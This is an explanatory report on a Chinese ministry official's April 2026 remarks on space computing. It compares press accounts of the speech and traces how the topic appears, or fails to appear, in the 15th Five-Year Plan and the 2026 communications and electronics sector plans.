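# China's April 2026 ministry statement on space computing and its place in the 15th Five-Year Plan

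## What is space computing, and how does China plan its industries?

On 3 April 2026, Zhao Ce, a deputy department head at China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), told a conference in Beijing that China was developing its space computing industry in a systematic and orderly way, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Three weeks earlier, the national legislature had approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets China's priorities for 2026 to 2030.

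Space computing (太空算力) means putting processors, storage and fast data links on satellites so that they can process data in orbit. Yang (2026), in *人工智能与太空算力双向奔赴*, a newspaper report on the conference, quotes a fuller definition from Li Jie of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute affiliated with MIIT. Li describes an information infrastructure in space that can compute, store and transport data. Li also calls for high-speed connections, so a lone satellite with a fast chip would meet only part of the definition. The connections between satellites are usually laser links, which let a constellation (a group of satellites that work as one system) share out its work.

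*Nation to advance space computing industry amid global race for tech edge* (Ma, 2026) compares an ordinary imaging satellite to a camera. The satellite takes pictures, stores them and, when it passes over a ground station, transmits the raw data for computers on Earth to analyse. A satellite company executive said there are four to eight passes a day, of five to ten minutes each, in a talk covered by *从“天数地算”到“天数天算” 算力新基建启航太空新时代* (Yang, 2025). That gives 20 to 80 minutes of contact a day. The two slogans in the article's title mean roughly "space data, ground computing" and "space data, space computing", and the industry wants to move from the first to the second. A satellite with servers, AI chips and storage on board can analyse the data itself, or pass it to a neighbouring satellite, and send down only the results, such as the positions of ships instead of pictures of the sea.

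### Two uses under one name

Li's definition leaves open whose data the satellites would process. It could be their own or that of people on the ground who need computing and don't much care where it happens. Reports on the subject often conflate these two uses, although they require very different machines.

On-orbit processing means processing satellites' own data in space. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of spacecraft constraints and costs, calls it "space-native processing" and places the computer close to the sensor, either to reduce the data sent to Earth or to let the spacecraft act immediately. China's Three-Body constellation, a project of Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, is an example. eHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) describes it as carrying AI models into orbit to turn raw observations into usable information at the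 source. The computers can be fairly modest. They have to keep up with the satellite's instruments and run on whatever electricity its solar panels can spare. On-orbit processing need not replace data centres on Earth. *StarMind* (2026), which proposes a way to spread such tasks across a constellation, keeps ground processing and moves work into orbit only where that saves time or makes better use of the satellites.

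The other use is the orbital data centre, a satellite or group of satellites that does general computing work, such as running AI models, for users on the ground. *Orbital Data Centers* notes that these satellites compete directly with data centres on Earth, because the users and most of the stored data are there. The Chengdu company ADAspace plans a network of this kind with 2,800 satellites, according to Xinhua's *From ground to orbit* (2026). Of these, 2,400 would be for inference (running finished AI models) and 400 for training new ones. Designs for large-scale AI work tend to use orbits with as much sunlight as possible. *When to compute in space* (2025) describes one that uses a dawn–dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and keeps a satellite in the sun almost all the time.

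Sunlight matters so much because this second use needs power on the scale of a data centre. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, predicts that AI training will be among the first jobs for orbital data centres, because it runs in batches and tolerates delay. The paper uses 100 megawatts as its example for a large data centre on the ground and 1 gigawatt for one in orbit. The orbital one would be made up of satellites that generate 27 kilowatts each, a figure based on the most advanced model that Starlink has deployed in bulk. Dividing by that figure gives about 3,700 satellites for 100 megawatts and 37,000 for 1 gigawatt, without allowing for time in the Earth's shadow.

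The uses overlap somewhat. In March 2026, ADAspace and Shanghai Jiao Tong University had a person steer a humanoid robot with spoken-style commands processed by a computer in orbit. Zhou (2026) describes the experiment in *将算力“搬”上天，我国加快太空算力产业生态培育*. Because the user and the robot were both on Earth, this was general computing from orbit, though on a tiny scale. The same satellites could also analyse images when nobody on the ground needed their computing power.

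Still, an argument for one use may not support the other. Limited contact time with ground stations is a reason to process a satellite's images on board, but not to train a chatbot there. Cheap solar power might justify an orbital data centre, but it has little to do with why anyone would want a flood map sooner. Zhao listed both real-time processing and low-cost energy as advantages of space computing without saying which use each belonged to, and Ma's article does the same. American writers also fail to separate the two uses. NSDPI, for example, discusses the Three-Body constellation under the heading of orbital data centres, though the constellation's best-documented job is handling satellite data. Chen, Song and Zhang (2026) take a clearer position in *Seizing strategic high ground of space computing power*, published in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They find the core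 value of space computing in places without network coverage, data that is hard to send down and tasks where minutes count, and say explicitly that it does not lie in replacing data centres on the ground.

### From Party recommendations to local plans

China has run its economy with five-year plans since 1953, but it had no law devoted to them until 12 March 2026. That day, the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, approved the 15th plan and passed a National Development Planning Law. According to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), the law mostly codifies existing practice.

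The process begins with the Communist Party, whose Central Committee issued its recommendations for the new plan in October 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns these into a draft, with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), its planning agency, leading the writing. The Party leadership and the State Council review the draft before it goes to the NPC for approval. The approved plan is formally called an outline (纲要), so this report calls it the Outline. *Five-Year Plan Focuses on Industrial System and Opening Up* (Hope, 2026) counts more than 40 research trips, over 50 symposiums and nearly 70,000 suggestions during consultation, which presumably gave ministries, provinces and companies many chances to lobby for a mention. But the Party settles the direction before the legislature sees a draft. *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明* (Li, 2026), the speech that presented the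 planning law to the NPC, describes this as the purpose of the system, saying the law is meant to ensure that the Party's positions become the will of the state through legal procedure.

Sector plans sit below the Outline. Each one sets out what a ministry wants a single industry to do over the same five years, so these plans are the natural place to look for quantities, deadlines and technical standards. Article 24 of the planning law (full text in Hubei Daily, 2026) requires them to agree with the Outline on goals, major tasks and major projects. Some industries may not get their own plan. The last chapter of the Outline calls for fewer and better plans and warns against redundant ones (EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*). Because space computing is such a young industry, it may well have to share a plan with telecommunications or spaceflight.

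Provinces, cities and counties write their own five-year outlines. A province sends its draft to the NDRC, which checks it against the national outline, and the provincial congress then votes on it. The city of Beijing had published its outline by 10 April 2026, when the newspaper that carried Zhou's article reported on the city's plans for four new urban districts. The law requires local governments to adapt their plans to local conditions, so a city with satellite factories can devote far more of its outline to the industry than the national outline does.

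Under Article 4, a five-year plan is meant to make the state's strategic intentions known, set the priorities of government work and guide the conduct of everyone else. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, adds that the industries and technologies featured in the plan are to receive preferential finance and policy support. An official who approves a project in a named industry runs little risk, especially since Article 34 makes progress under the plan an important reference in judging the performance of departments and localities. The Outline also says that financial policy will support the key areas it names, which gives banks a similar signal. Companies can infer where permits, land and credit are likely to be easier to get.

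However, a mention in the plan does not come with a set amount of money. Article 27 gives the plan's major tasks and projects priority for central government funds, but leaves the management of those funds to the budget laws. The plan also does not bind the state as a contract would. The State Council can propose changes partway through, with the Party's consent, and the NPC's Standing Committee can approve them. Officials who abuse their powers or neglect their duties in planning work are liable under Article 35, but no article sets a penalty for a ministry that misses a target.

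The Outline also distinguishes binding targets from indicative ones. For binding targets in public services, environmental protection and security, the government undertakes to assign responsibility to particular bodies. Targets for industrial development, including space computing, are indicative, and the government undertakes only to create favourable conditions. Even these conditions have sometimes been missing. Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, acknowledged in an April 2025 speech, printed in the same official gazette as Li's, that the goals of past plans and the policy tools for reaching them had not always matched. On paper, the new law should help align them. *National Development Planning Law* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese policy website, interprets the law as part of a longer effort to take back discretion from ministries and local governments. If so, ministries will find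 it harder than before to promote industries that the Outline omits, and easier to promote those it includes.

### The ministry, the space agency, the institute and the manufacturer

MIIT regulates industry and telecommunications, and its responsibilities include computing capacity on the ground. At a press conference on 21 April 2026, MIIT vice minister Zhang Yunming said that China's AI computing capacity was 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second), according to China Electronics News' *电子信息制造业新产品、新模式、新场景不断涌现* (2026). Zhao works in the department for information and communications development, so he approaches space computing from the perspective of networks and data centres.

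The China National Space Administration (CNSA), the government's civil space agency, approaches space computing through its work on satellites. Yu Guobin, deputy head of its commercial spaceflight department, told Yang's newspaper that the agency had begun a feasibility study for a computing constellation. CNSA is closely tied to MIIT through Shan Zhongde, who heads the space agency and is also a vice minister at MIIT (Tianjiang Shuo, 2026, *CNSA Holds Enterprise Roundtable on High-Quality Commercial Space Development*).

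CAICT has no regulatory power. It supplies MIIT and the industry with research, statistics and, in Li's case, definitions. It also brings companies together through an industry body it initiated, which includes the space computing committee founded at the April conference. The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) is the main state-owned maker of rockets and satellites, and much of the hardware would have to come from it or its private competitors. Yang Liang, who spoke to Chinese reporters that spring about the strategic value of space computing, is chief engineer of the Xi'an Microelectronics Technology Institute, a CASC subsidiary that makes chips for spacecraft.

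Within MIIT, Zhao ranks below the head of his department, Xie Cun, who ranks below the vice ministers. He can tell an audience what the department is working on, but his remarks don't have the force of a published plan. Other plans, annual targets and central spending have to conform to the Outline, and the planning law gives no standing to remarks at a conference. Press coverage can obscure this difference. In Ma's article, the opening news that China is "set to roll out policies" is attributed to the country's top industry regulator, but Zhao is the only person from the regulator quoted. Still, deputy department heads in Chinese ministries seldom improvise industrial policy in public. Zhang, the vice minister, also endorsed early research on space computing at the press conference on 21 April, according to GMT8 Press' *Support the advance research of space computing power technology* (2026),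 so Zhao was probably giving the ministry's view and not just his own.

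## What did the ministry official say on 3 April 2026?

Zhao spoke at the 2026 Space Computing Industry Conference in Yizhuang, a development zone in south-east Beijing. MIIT does not seem to have published his speech, so readers have to piece it together from press reports that mostly share the same few sentences. The fullest is Cui Shuang's *我国将加快太空算力产业生态培育* (2026), in Science and Technology Daily. Zhou, writing for Xinhua, and Yang, for China Securities Journal, report much of the same material and add a phrase or two. English coverage includes CGTN's *China steps up space computing industry development* (2026), a short Xinhua item from the day after the speech, and Ma's article in China Daily. The ministry posted on the social media platform WeChat on 7 April. According to Global Times (2026), the post cited a report by China Central Television, so the ministry seems to have been relaying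 the broadcaster's account of the speech.

### Advantages and progress

Zhao opened by describing a new technological revolution, faster breakthroughs in AI and aerospace, and competition between countries over the industries of the future, according to GMT8 Press' *Locking in the global "top echelon," China is accelerating the cultivation* (2026), which summarises the WeChat post. This opening is general enough to suit almost any Chinese official's speech on a new technology, but it is also the closest Zhao came in any of these reports to giving AI as a reason for space computing.

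Zhao named three advantages: real-time processing in orbit, low-cost energy and wide coverage. The reports differ on the benefits these would bring. In Cui's account, space computing would make the handling of satellite data more efficient, strengthen China's ability to develop energy in space and extend the uses of networks. Zhou and Yang list the last two, but give better coverage and resistance to interference (抗干扰) instead of the first. Zhao probably mentioned all four benefits, and each reporter left one out. Ma translates the interference point as "anti-jamming", which suggests deliberate interference by an enemy. The Chinese term also covers accidental interference, and Zhao does not explain which he meant in any of the reports.

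The energy benefit Zhao described was apparently that computers in orbit would help China get better at collecting and using solar power there. He may also have thought that they would relieve the power grid on the ground, but that claim isn't in any of the reports. However, Ma introduces the three advantages with the words "compared with ground-based data centers", which are missing from the Chinese reports. If Zhao used those words, he was inviting a comparison between orbital data centres and those on the ground. If Ma added them for context, the speech may have been mainly about satellites that process their own data.

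Zhao described China's progress in upbeat terms but gave no figures. He said that China had gradually begun to build and test computing networks in space, that several constellation plans were under way, that test satellites had performed successfully in orbit, and that the deployment of large AI models there was advancing steadily. He was presumably referring to the Three-Body constellation, among others. Its first 12 satellites were launched in May 2025, and Zhejiang Lab had since deployed and verified ten AI models and applications on them, according to media reports cited by Global Times.

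CGTN adds that China had "accelerated technological breakthroughs". The Chinese term, 技术攻关, means working on a hard technical problem, whether or not anyone has solved it. Cui reports only that work on AI chips for satellites and on laser links had sped up. The WeChat post with Zhao's remarks also included the claim that China was the first country to run a networked computing constellation in orbit, and so belonged to the world's top tier. GMT8 Press attributes that claim to Xie Lina of CAICT.

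### Difficulties and tasks

In a single sentence, Zhao acknowledged problems with chip performance, communication between satellites, power supply and heat, and spoke of seizing the opportunities of an emerging industry. Cui and Yang both report the problems, but CGTN and Ma leave them out, and Global Times mentions "pressing challenges" without naming them. People who followed the speech in English therefore learned about the advantages but very little about the problems.

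Zhao listed power as both an advantage and a difficulty. Sunlight is free, but the panels and batteries that turn it into a steady supply have to fit on a rocket and survive in orbit.

All four difficulties on Zhao's list are engineering problems. The list, as the reporters give it, doesn't mention costs, customers or launch capacity. Other people in Yang's article worried at least as much about money. Song Zhengji, a researcher at a Beijing spacecraft design institute, estimated that computing in space cost about ten times as much as on the ground and thought closing the gap might take another ten years or so. Lu Jianhua, a Tsinghua University professor, warned of endless trouble if nobody could say who would pay.

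The tasks come under three headings in Cui's report:

- **Policy.** Government departments should cooperate more closely, study where the technology and the industry are heading, and plan policies to guide the building and use of space computing.
- **Technology.** The state should support early research and gradually build up standards for hardware, software, networks and security. It should also promote the development of laser links and radiation-tolerant chips, which keep working under the particle radiation found in space.
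- **Applications.** The industry should look for uses in the real-time processing of satellite images, in improving communications, and in positioning and timing. It should try out satellites that combine communication, navigation, imaging and computing, and process data in orbit for emergency communications and the low-altitude economy (drones, air taxis and other business in the lowest layer of airspace). Computing should also merge with satellite internet.

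CGTN reports one more task that doesn't appear in Cui, Zhou or Yang, which is to support "qualified localities" in entering the industry in line with local conditions. This is probably a translation of a stock formula, 支持有条件的地方因地制宜, that lets a ministry encourage only some local governments. As far as the reports show, Zhao did not explain what would qualify a place.

The applications are much closer to on-orbit processing than to orbital data centres. Most involve data that satellites collect or relay anyway. The low-altitude economy is a partial exception, since a satellite might process data for drones beyond the reach of ground networks, but this is still very different from training AI models in orbit. Nothing on the list would need a satellite network with the power supply of a large data centre. Low-cost energy is the most important advantage for such a network, but the only listed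 task that might call for it is general support for research.

It is also unclear how much of this was a promise. Cui introduces the tasks with "he suggested" (他建议). Zhou says they will happen, and Yang says MIIT will do them. In CGTN's version, "more efforts should be made". All four may have been working from the same sentences. Chinese officials often list verbs without a subject (deepen cooperation, strengthen innovation), so a reporter has to decide whether the speaker is making a pledge or giving advice. The more cautious reading is that Zhao set out a direction in which his ministry expected to work, along with others.

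The verb Zhao used for the policy task, 谋划 (think through and plan), is also weak. An official with a document close to publication would more likely have used 制定 (draw up) or 出台 (issue). Ma's "set to roll out policies" therefore sounds more imminent than anything in the Chinese reports.

### "Systematic and orderly"

CGTN's report opens by saying that China is accelerating the industry "in a systematic and orderly manner", a paraphrase that seems to merge what Zhao said about planning with what he said about the industry's growth. In the Chinese reports, he called for stronger systematic planning (系统谋划), early preparation, deeper cultivation of the industry and joint work on hard problems, and finally for promoting the industry's development in a solid and orderly way (扎实有序). Ma keeps the two phrases separate and translates the second as "solid and orderly", while Global Times has "steadily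 and orderly". Both are closer to the Chinese than CGTN's version, which omits 扎实. That word describes thorough work on firm foundations and makes the original sound a little more cautious.

"Accelerating" has also been applied to something different. Zhao spoke of speeding up technical work and the cultivation of an "industrial ecosystem", meaning the suppliers, research groups and customers that an industry needs. Speeding up these preparations is a more modest aim than speeding up the industry itself, for which he used 推动, to promote or push forward.

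In Chinese industrial policy, "orderly" (有序) often signals that the state wants an industry to grow but also wants to influence who builds what, where and how fast. Officials tend to use the word when many companies and local governments are entering the same field at once. In October 2020, for example, NDRC spokesperson Meng Wei told a press conference that companies with no experience, technology or skilled staff were entering chipmaking. Meng said that some local governments were starting projects blindly, which risked low-quality duplication, and that a few projects had stalled and left factory buildings empty. The NDRC's response was to guide the industry in an orderly way (有序引导) and concentrate it in fewer companies and places.

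MIIT uses the same phrase for computing on the ground. At the press conference on 21 April, vice minister Zhang Yunming spoke of guiding the construction of computing infrastructure in an orderly way, with national hubs, regional centres and smaller sites near users, according to China Electronics News. In its five-year plan for information and communications, issued in September, the ministry calls for the orderly deployment of clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more AI chips, the Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026) reported. For space computing, little of which is in orbit yet, the ministry calls in the same passage only for exploratory research and cultivating an ecosystem.

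"Orderly" can also mean little more than "on track". Cui's article uses it this way to describe the progress of both the constellation plans and CNSA's feasibility study.

Zhao's "orderly" probably falls somewhere in between. He doesn't warn about duplicated investment or propose limits on who may build in any of the reports. But "qualified localities" implies that some localities are not qualified, and it is sensible to study industry trends before encouraging anyone to spend. The ministry soon had more reason to watch for duplication, because by early June Beijing, Tianjin and Chengdu had all launched research institutes or innovation centres for space computing, according to *Chinese cities make forays into space computing* (2026) from CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. MIIT most likely wanted the industry to advance step by step and was leaving itself room to steer it.

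### Who gave which reason

Press coverage tends to mix the ministry's arguments for space computing with other people's. Zhou, for instance, explains why the industry is taking off with the advantages Zhao listed, then moves on to other people's arguments about electricity and data security. A quick reader could easily attribute all of them to the ministry. The table separates Zhao's reasons from those other people gave in coverage of the conference.

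| Reason | Zhao | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time processing | Named as an advantage | Xie Lina (CAICT), Yu Guobin (CNSA) |
| Low-cost energy | Named as an advantage | Li Jie and Xie Lina (CAICT), on solar power |
| Wide coverage | Named as an advantage | Yu Guobin, Li Jie, Xie Lina |
| Resistance to interference | Named as a benefit | – |
| AI's demand for computing and the limits of data centres on the ground | Mentioned only advances in AI | Yu Guobin and Xie Lina, on the limits; the reporters Cui and Yang, on demand |
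| Competition between countries | Mentioned in general terms | Yu Guobin |
| Data security | – | Yang Liang (Xi'an Microelectronics Technology Institute) |
| Reusable rockets | – | Zhang Xiaodong (LandSpace) |

Zhao therefore did not make the argument from AI's demand for electricity, which is probably the best-known case for computing in space. The line about explosive growth in AI demand at the top of Cui's article is the reporter's own. Yu Guobin of CNSA made the fullest case at the conference, saying data centres on the ground were running into limits on energy, land, cooling and coverage and could not meet future demand. Yu said space computing could solve the energy and space problems at their root. Li Jie was more careful, saying solar power in orbit could be a strong supplement to energy on the ground.

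Their jobs may explain some of the difference. An official whose department looks after data centres on the ground has less reason than a space agency official to announce that those centres are reaching their limits.

People's Daily followed the same pattern when it returned to the subject on 21 July. Wang Zheng's *太空算力，将数据中心搬上天* (2026) cites a different source for each of three pressures behind space computing. Guo Liang of CAICT explains AI's demand for computing, and Wang Shangguang of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications explains the need for speed. Zhao addresses the third, the scramble for orbits and radio frequencies, and calls space computing a key field of technological rivalry between great powers, which is blunter than the April remark about future industries.

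The remarks about reusable rockets came from Zhang Xiaodong, chief designer of LandSpace's Zhuque-3, who spoke at the same conference. Zhao does not mention rockets in any of the reports. *LandSpace's Zhang Xiaodong* (Tianjiang Shuo, 2026) reports that Zhang called reusable rockets the core solution to China's shortage of launches. But they were not yet a reason why space computing had become practical. Zhang told Zhou that China was still some distance from using them routinely, and the Zhuque-3 had failed to recover its first stage fully on its maiden flight in December 2025.

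### No targets, dates or budget

The reports contain no target from Zhao for the number of satellites or the amount of computing power in orbit, and no deadline, budget or named project for MIIT to run. Reporters shorten speeches, but a figure or date would have been the most newsworthy part of this one, particularly for China Securities Journal, which writes for investors, so Zhao almost certainly gave neither. MIIT does give numbers when it has them, as it did for AI computing capacity on the ground. The more concrete announcements at the conference were the industry committee and CNSA's study, neither of which was a project of Zhao's department.

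Companies had practical reasons to want more. In the same speech, according to Tianjiang Shuo, Zhang asked for planners to decide in advance when the large constellations would go up and how many launches they would need, so that rocket makers could expand in time. Zhang also wanted standard connections between rockets and satellites, help with coastal launch sites and recovery at sea, and permits that cover launches in batches. Launch permits are largely outside the field of a department of information and communications. Zhao also gave no timetable for computing satellites, which would have been closer to the department's field.

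The ministry's message had barely changed by July. The tasks that Wang Zheng attributes to Zhao come under the same three headings as in April, partly in the same words. But where the April task was to plan policies, the July task was to improve the "policy system" (政策体系), which implies that a system already existed. Zhao again gave no date.

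## What does the 15th Five-Year Plan say about space computing?

The Outline's Chinese text never uses the term 太空算力 (space computing) in its 62 chapters or 23 boxes of targets and projects. The word 太空 (outer space) occurs in only one sentence, which is about defence and security. 算力 (computing power) occurs far more often, but always about facilities on the ground or with no location given.

The plan has no line specifically on space computing, most likely because the drafters thought it too young. They had room for details such as the layered subscription charges on internet televisions, and their box on new industries names gallium oxide and diamond as chip materials. They had probably heard of space computing, since the first Three-Body satellites had been in orbit for ten months when the NPC voted. Supporters of the industry have to rely on passages about spaceflight, satellites and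 data centres, some of which also help the sceptics.

### Spaceflight as an emerging industry

Chapter 5 of the Outline has two lists of industries to promote. The "strategic emerging industries" include new-generation information technology, robots, biomedicine, and aviation and spaceflight (航空航天). The government wants these to grow quickly through regional clusters and large-scale demonstrations. For the "industries of the future", which are at an earlier stage, the Outline lists quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces, embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and 6G mobile networks.

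Space computing is on neither list. Zhao spoke of it in connection with the industries of the future, which seems a better fit than spaceflight or information technology, though a company could argue for either. For future industries, the Outline calls for trying out several technical approaches, looking for workable business models and sharing the investment risk. This makes sense for a technology that still costs far more than its equivalent on the ground. The government intends to keep identifying future industries and adjusting its choices (动态调整), so it could probably add space computing to the list before 2030 without going back to the NPC.

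The commercial space item in Box 3 is more relevant to space computing. It calls for work on high-power energy systems, general-purpose onboard computers, lighter rocket structures, joint design of rockets and satellites, and reusable launch vehicles. It also calls for larger-scale production of rockets and satellites and more commercial launch capacity, and ends with the sentence on defence. Elsewhere, the Outline includes a world-class commercial launch site in Hainan and, under deep-space exploration, a reusable heavy-lift rocket.

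An operator of computing satellites could use everything on that list, but so could many other companies. Radar satellites, large communications satellites and electric thrusters all need high-power energy systems. An onboard computer (星载计算机) normally runs the satellite itself, pointing it, managing its power and carrying out commands. A "general-purpose" one is probably a standard model that manufacturers can fit to many kinds of satellite, which would suit the call for larger-scale production. The text doesn't support reading the phrase as a reference to AI servers.

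Box 3 also gives no quantities, and the plan sets no number of launches, satellites or kilowatts for commercial spaceflight. It does give numbers for established technologies, such as 110 gigawatts of nuclear power in operation and 500,000 new base stations for 5G-A, an upgraded form of 5G.

CNSA already had an action plan for commercial spaceflight, covering 2025 to 2027. It ends three years before the Outline does. If the agency writes a successor, its feasibility study for a computing constellation may be ready in time to influence the new plan.

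### Satellites that also compute

Chapter 7, on infrastructure, calls for coordinating the construction of satellite systems for communication, navigation and remote sensing, and for speeding up the assembly of a low-orbit satellite internet constellation. The main text doesn't mention computing on satellites. It appears only at the end of the satellite internet item in Box 7, where the Outline proposes a service system that spans space, air and ground and combines communication, navigation, sensing and computing (通导感算融合).

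The Outline's closest reference to space computing is the single character 算, meaning computing. The Outline doesn't specify where the computing would happen, and a system that spans space and ground could do it in either place. The same sentence calls for users to share remote-sensing satellites and their data, so 算 probably refers to processing satellite data. That reading would support on-orbit processing but provide little basis for an orbital data centre.

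Zhao's call in April to try out satellites with the same four functions follows this passage closely. He was probably giving his department's interpretation of Box 7, so this part of the speech had a firmer basis in national policy than the term's absence would suggest. His point about low-cost energy had no such basis, since the Outline discusses solar power at length but only on the ground, and never proposes using sunlight in orbit to run data centres.

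Chapter 7 also opens with a rule that all infrastructure should be built moderately, but not excessively, ahead of demand (适度超前、不过度超前). Chinese planners have long favoured building early, on the theory that a railway or a fibre network creates some of its own traffic. Chapter 16 of the Outline repeats the warning against excess for government investment, calling for officials to avoid premature construction and projects that yield little or nothing.

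The 15th Five-Year Plan gives no test for what is excessive. A dozen experimental satellites would surely not count, because their purpose is to find out whether demand exists. A constellation of thousands, built with public money for AI customers who can rent cheaper computing on the ground, would be much harder to defend. Private investors have more freedom, since the warning in Chapter 16 covers only government investment.

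### The national computing network

The passages on computing describe ground-based facilities. Chapter 12 of the Outline calls for coordinated planning and orderly building (有序建设) of computing facilities, with priority for clusters at national hubs. It allows regions with suitable conditions to develop computing "moderately" where users need a fast response. MIIT's reference to orderly construction therefore comes from the Outline, and Zhao's reference to qualified localities may too. But the Outline also uses "orderly" for coastal nuclear power, the low-altitude economy and smaller school classes, so the word alone is weak evidence of how tightly the state means to control an industry.

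The hubs belong to a programme called East Data, West Computing (东数西算), which sends computing work from the crowded eastern provinces to western ones with more land and energy. Box 7 adds a national integrated computing network, with a platform to monitor and dispatch capacity and common standards for pooling and connecting it. The network resembles an electricity grid, where users don't need to know which power station supplies their electricity. The Outline makes no provision for satellites to join the network, though in principle they could supply computing capacity to it. Its response to computing's electricity needs is to plan data centres and green power together.

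The 15th Five-Year Plan does not order the construction of super-large AI clusters, even on the ground. For them it uses the verb 论证, which means to study whether something is justified. Orbital data centres of similar size would cost more and carry more technical risk, so the government is unlikely to move faster on them.

Leaving the term out makes central support harder to get, because Chapter 62 of the Outline says that projects are to follow the plan, and that money, land and other resources are to follow the projects. An official who wants that support for a computing constellation has to present it as commercial spaceflight, satellite internet or research, and compete with everything else under that heading. The same chapter does allow projects in preparation to move to construction before 2030 once conditions are right. CNSA's constellation could do so if the feasibility study is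 favourable and the government accepts the constellation as a major project.

### One clause in the communications plan

The term first appeared in a formal plan in September, after a preview in the spring. On 21 April, Zhang Yunming promised to support forward-looking research (前瞻研究). That was already narrower than Zhao's speech, which had also covered standards, applications and local governments.

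MIIT then published its five-year plan for information and communications in early September. The 20-page plan covers space computing in one 17-character clause, 探索太空算力技术前瞻研究及生态培育, or roughly "explore forward-looking research on space computing technology and the cultivation of an ecosystem". Zhang had promised to support the research, but in the plan MIIT only undertakes to explore it. The change may be accidental, but combining "explore" with "forward-looking" makes the wording very tentative for a Chinese plan.

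The communications plan uses firmer verbs for other projects. The ministry will accelerate (加快) the national computing network, deploy (部署) large AI clusters and promote (推广) phones that connect directly to satellites. The plan uses "explore" for space computing and for airships and solar-powered drones that could carry communications equipment high in the atmosphere. A later passage calls for building base stations in the stratosphere for use in disasters, so "explore" doesn't always mean that construction is far off. The plan has no similar passage calling for space computing to be built.

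The clause is in the section on computing facilities, next to data centres, rather than in the section on satellite networks. This suggests the ministry thinks of space computing as another kind of computing capacity, although most of the applications Zhao listed were for handling satellite data. Even so, none of the three levels of facilities planned in the computing section is in orbit.

The satellite passages of the communications plan are more useful to the industry, even though they don't use the term "space computing". The plan says each low-orbit internet satellite should be able to carry more than 100 gigabits per second and support links to other satellites and onboard processing (星上处理). On a communications satellite, onboard processing usually means decoding and routing signals, which takes much less computing than running a large AI model. The plan also calls for faster development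 of optical equipment that sends at least 100 gigabits per second between satellites or to the ground. This covers Zhao's task of promoting laser links, and the work will probably go ahead whatever happens to space computing, because satellite internet needs the same equipment.

The communications plan omits several of Zhao's other tasks. It lists the main fields for new standards, including computing networks, quantum communication and satellite internet, but not space computing. It doesn't mention radiation-tolerant chips either, though they would fit better in a plan for the electronics industry. The ministry also doesn't announce the guiding policies that Zhao mentioned in April.

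Zhao's department presumably had a large part in writing the plan, so the plan is a good test of how much of the speech would make it into a formal document. Only research and the ecosystem did, in a single clause. Space computing is now part of a plan whose progress the ministry has to review halfway through and at the end. But the clause gives no figure, so almost any research project would count as progress.

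### What the targets leave out

The communications plan opens with 13 indicators. Four of them show what the ministry expects of computing and the infrastructure around it.

| Indicator | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity (EFLOPS) | 1,590 | 9,800 |
| Advanced data storage (billion gigabytes) | 540 | 1,700 |
| Total electricity use of new large data centres, divided by the use of their computing equipment | 1.25 | Below 1.2 |
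| Investment in information infrastructure over the preceding five years (trillion yuan) | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The plan gives no figure for computing in orbit. AI computing capacity on the ground should grow about sixfold, or 44% a year on average. Putting 1% of the 2030 total in space would require 98 EFLOPS there.

Computing capacity has grown much faster than the target requires. Zhu (2026), in *电子信息制造业迎重磅规划，明确四大方向、30万亿营收目标*, reports that capacity at the end of June 2026 was 177% higher than a year earlier. If it kept growing at that rate from the 2025 figure, China would pass 9,800 EFLOPS before the end of 2027. Such growth seldom lasts, and a shortage of chips or electricity could slow it. Even so, the ministry seems to have chosen a target it was confident of reaching. Since it was this cautious about data centres that companies are already building, it was unlikely to set a numerical target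 for computing in orbit.

The investment figures also seem to leave little room for an expensive new venture. Under the communications plan, five-year investment would rise by only 0.1 trillion yuan from the previous five years, while AI computing multiplies. However, the figures cover telecommunications operators and larger internet companies, so they may miss substantial spending by satellite makers and research laboratories like the one behind Three-Body.

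### "Full-chain deployment"

About a week later, on 15 September, MIIT and the NDRC released a five-year plan for electronics manufacturing that used stronger wording. According to Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for electronic information manufacturing sector* (2026), the plan includes efforts to "accelerate full-chain deployment of space computing". In English this sounds like a decision to launch satellites, which seems to contradict the cautious clause in the communications plan.

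It probably means that China should develop suppliers for all the parts of a space computing system, such as chips, servers, power equipment and laser terminals. "Full-chain" (全链条) is a common phrase in Chinese industrial policy for work on every stage of an industry, from materials and components to finished products and their use. The electronics plan also uses it for integrated circuits. "Deployment" could translate either 部署 or 布局, and officials use both words for setting up an industry as well as for placing equipment.

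The neighboring items also support this reading. Xinhua lists space computing between integrated optical-electronic platforms and secure control systems for self-driving cars, both of which electronics companies design and sell. A plan for manufacturers is more likely to call for radiation-tolerant chips than for a satellite constellation.

The line also seems to be a small part of the plan. None of the 17 task headings listed by People's Daily Online mentions space computing. The four areas the plan singles out for new growth are energy electronics, positioning and timing, AI hardware, and electronics for particular industries such as cars and medicine. Chinese-language coverage in Science and Technology Daily, Zhu's article and Xinhua's explainer doesn't mention space computing. Journalists with the full plan evidently found other things more important, such as the goal of more than 30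 trillion yuan in revenue by 2030.

Still, a province that wants to support a maker of satellite computers can now cite a document signed by the NDRC, which checks the province's five-year outline. The document should also discourage provinces from all doing so at once. According to Xinhua's explainer, the document calls for planning and early warnings on production capacity in individual branches of the industry, and for action against "involution" (内卷), the Chinese term for ruinous competition among companies making the same thing.

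The two September plans are easier to reconcile given who has to carry them out. Communications officials deal with networks that must work and find paying users, and they have promised only to look into research on space computing. Electronics officials deal with factories, and they can encourage a company to develop a tougher chip or a better laser terminal before anyone knows whether orbital data centres will be profitable, because communications and imaging satellites will need such parts anyway.

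## Could computing in orbit relieve the power demand of AI data centres?

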